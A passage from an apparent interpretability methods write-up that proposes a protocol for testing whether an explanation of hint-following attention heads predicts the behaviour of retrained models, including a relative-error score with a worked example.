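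4. **Train the models or change the inputs.** Several datasets and random seeds are necessary, and some of the datasets should put real pressure on the mechanism. If the claim covers new kinds of prompt, the researchers should test those separately with the weights unchanged, so that they can tell the two causes of failure apart.
5. **Compare the result with two alternatives.** One is a forecast that uses only the original model's behaviour and a description of the training data. The other is an explanation refitted to each new model.
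6. **Report every run.** This includes the runs in which the heads stopped mattering or reversed, and the ones in which training itself went wrong.

The comparison in step 5 shows whether the explanation was worth having. Suppose the researchers use it to predict how often each new model will follow hints on a separate set of prompts. If $E$ is the average error of a prediction, the explanation's score is

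$$\frac{E_{\text{behaviour only}} - E_{\text{old explanation}}}{E_{\text{behaviour only}} - E_{\text{refitted explanation}}}.$$

If the behaviour-only forecast has an error of 12 percentage points, the old explanation 7 and the refitted one 4, the score is $(12-7)/(12-4) = 5/8$. The old explanation therefore provides about 63% of the improvement that a new analysis would. A score near zero means that looking inside the original model didn't help to predict the new ones, even if the same heads still matter. The refitted explanation indicates how well an explanation of this kind can do, but it isn't a forecast because it uses the new model. If its error is only slightly smaller than that of the behaviour-only forecast, the denominator is close to zero and the researchers should report the three errors instead of the score.

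Parts of this protocol are already in use. Duan set a criterion in advance for predicting probe failure, and Gupta and colleagues set one in advance for their tests of the hint-following heads.

If the prediction fails for one kind of training, the researchers can narrow the claim to exclude that kind. They then need new runs to test the narrower claim, because they chose its limits to fit the results they already had.
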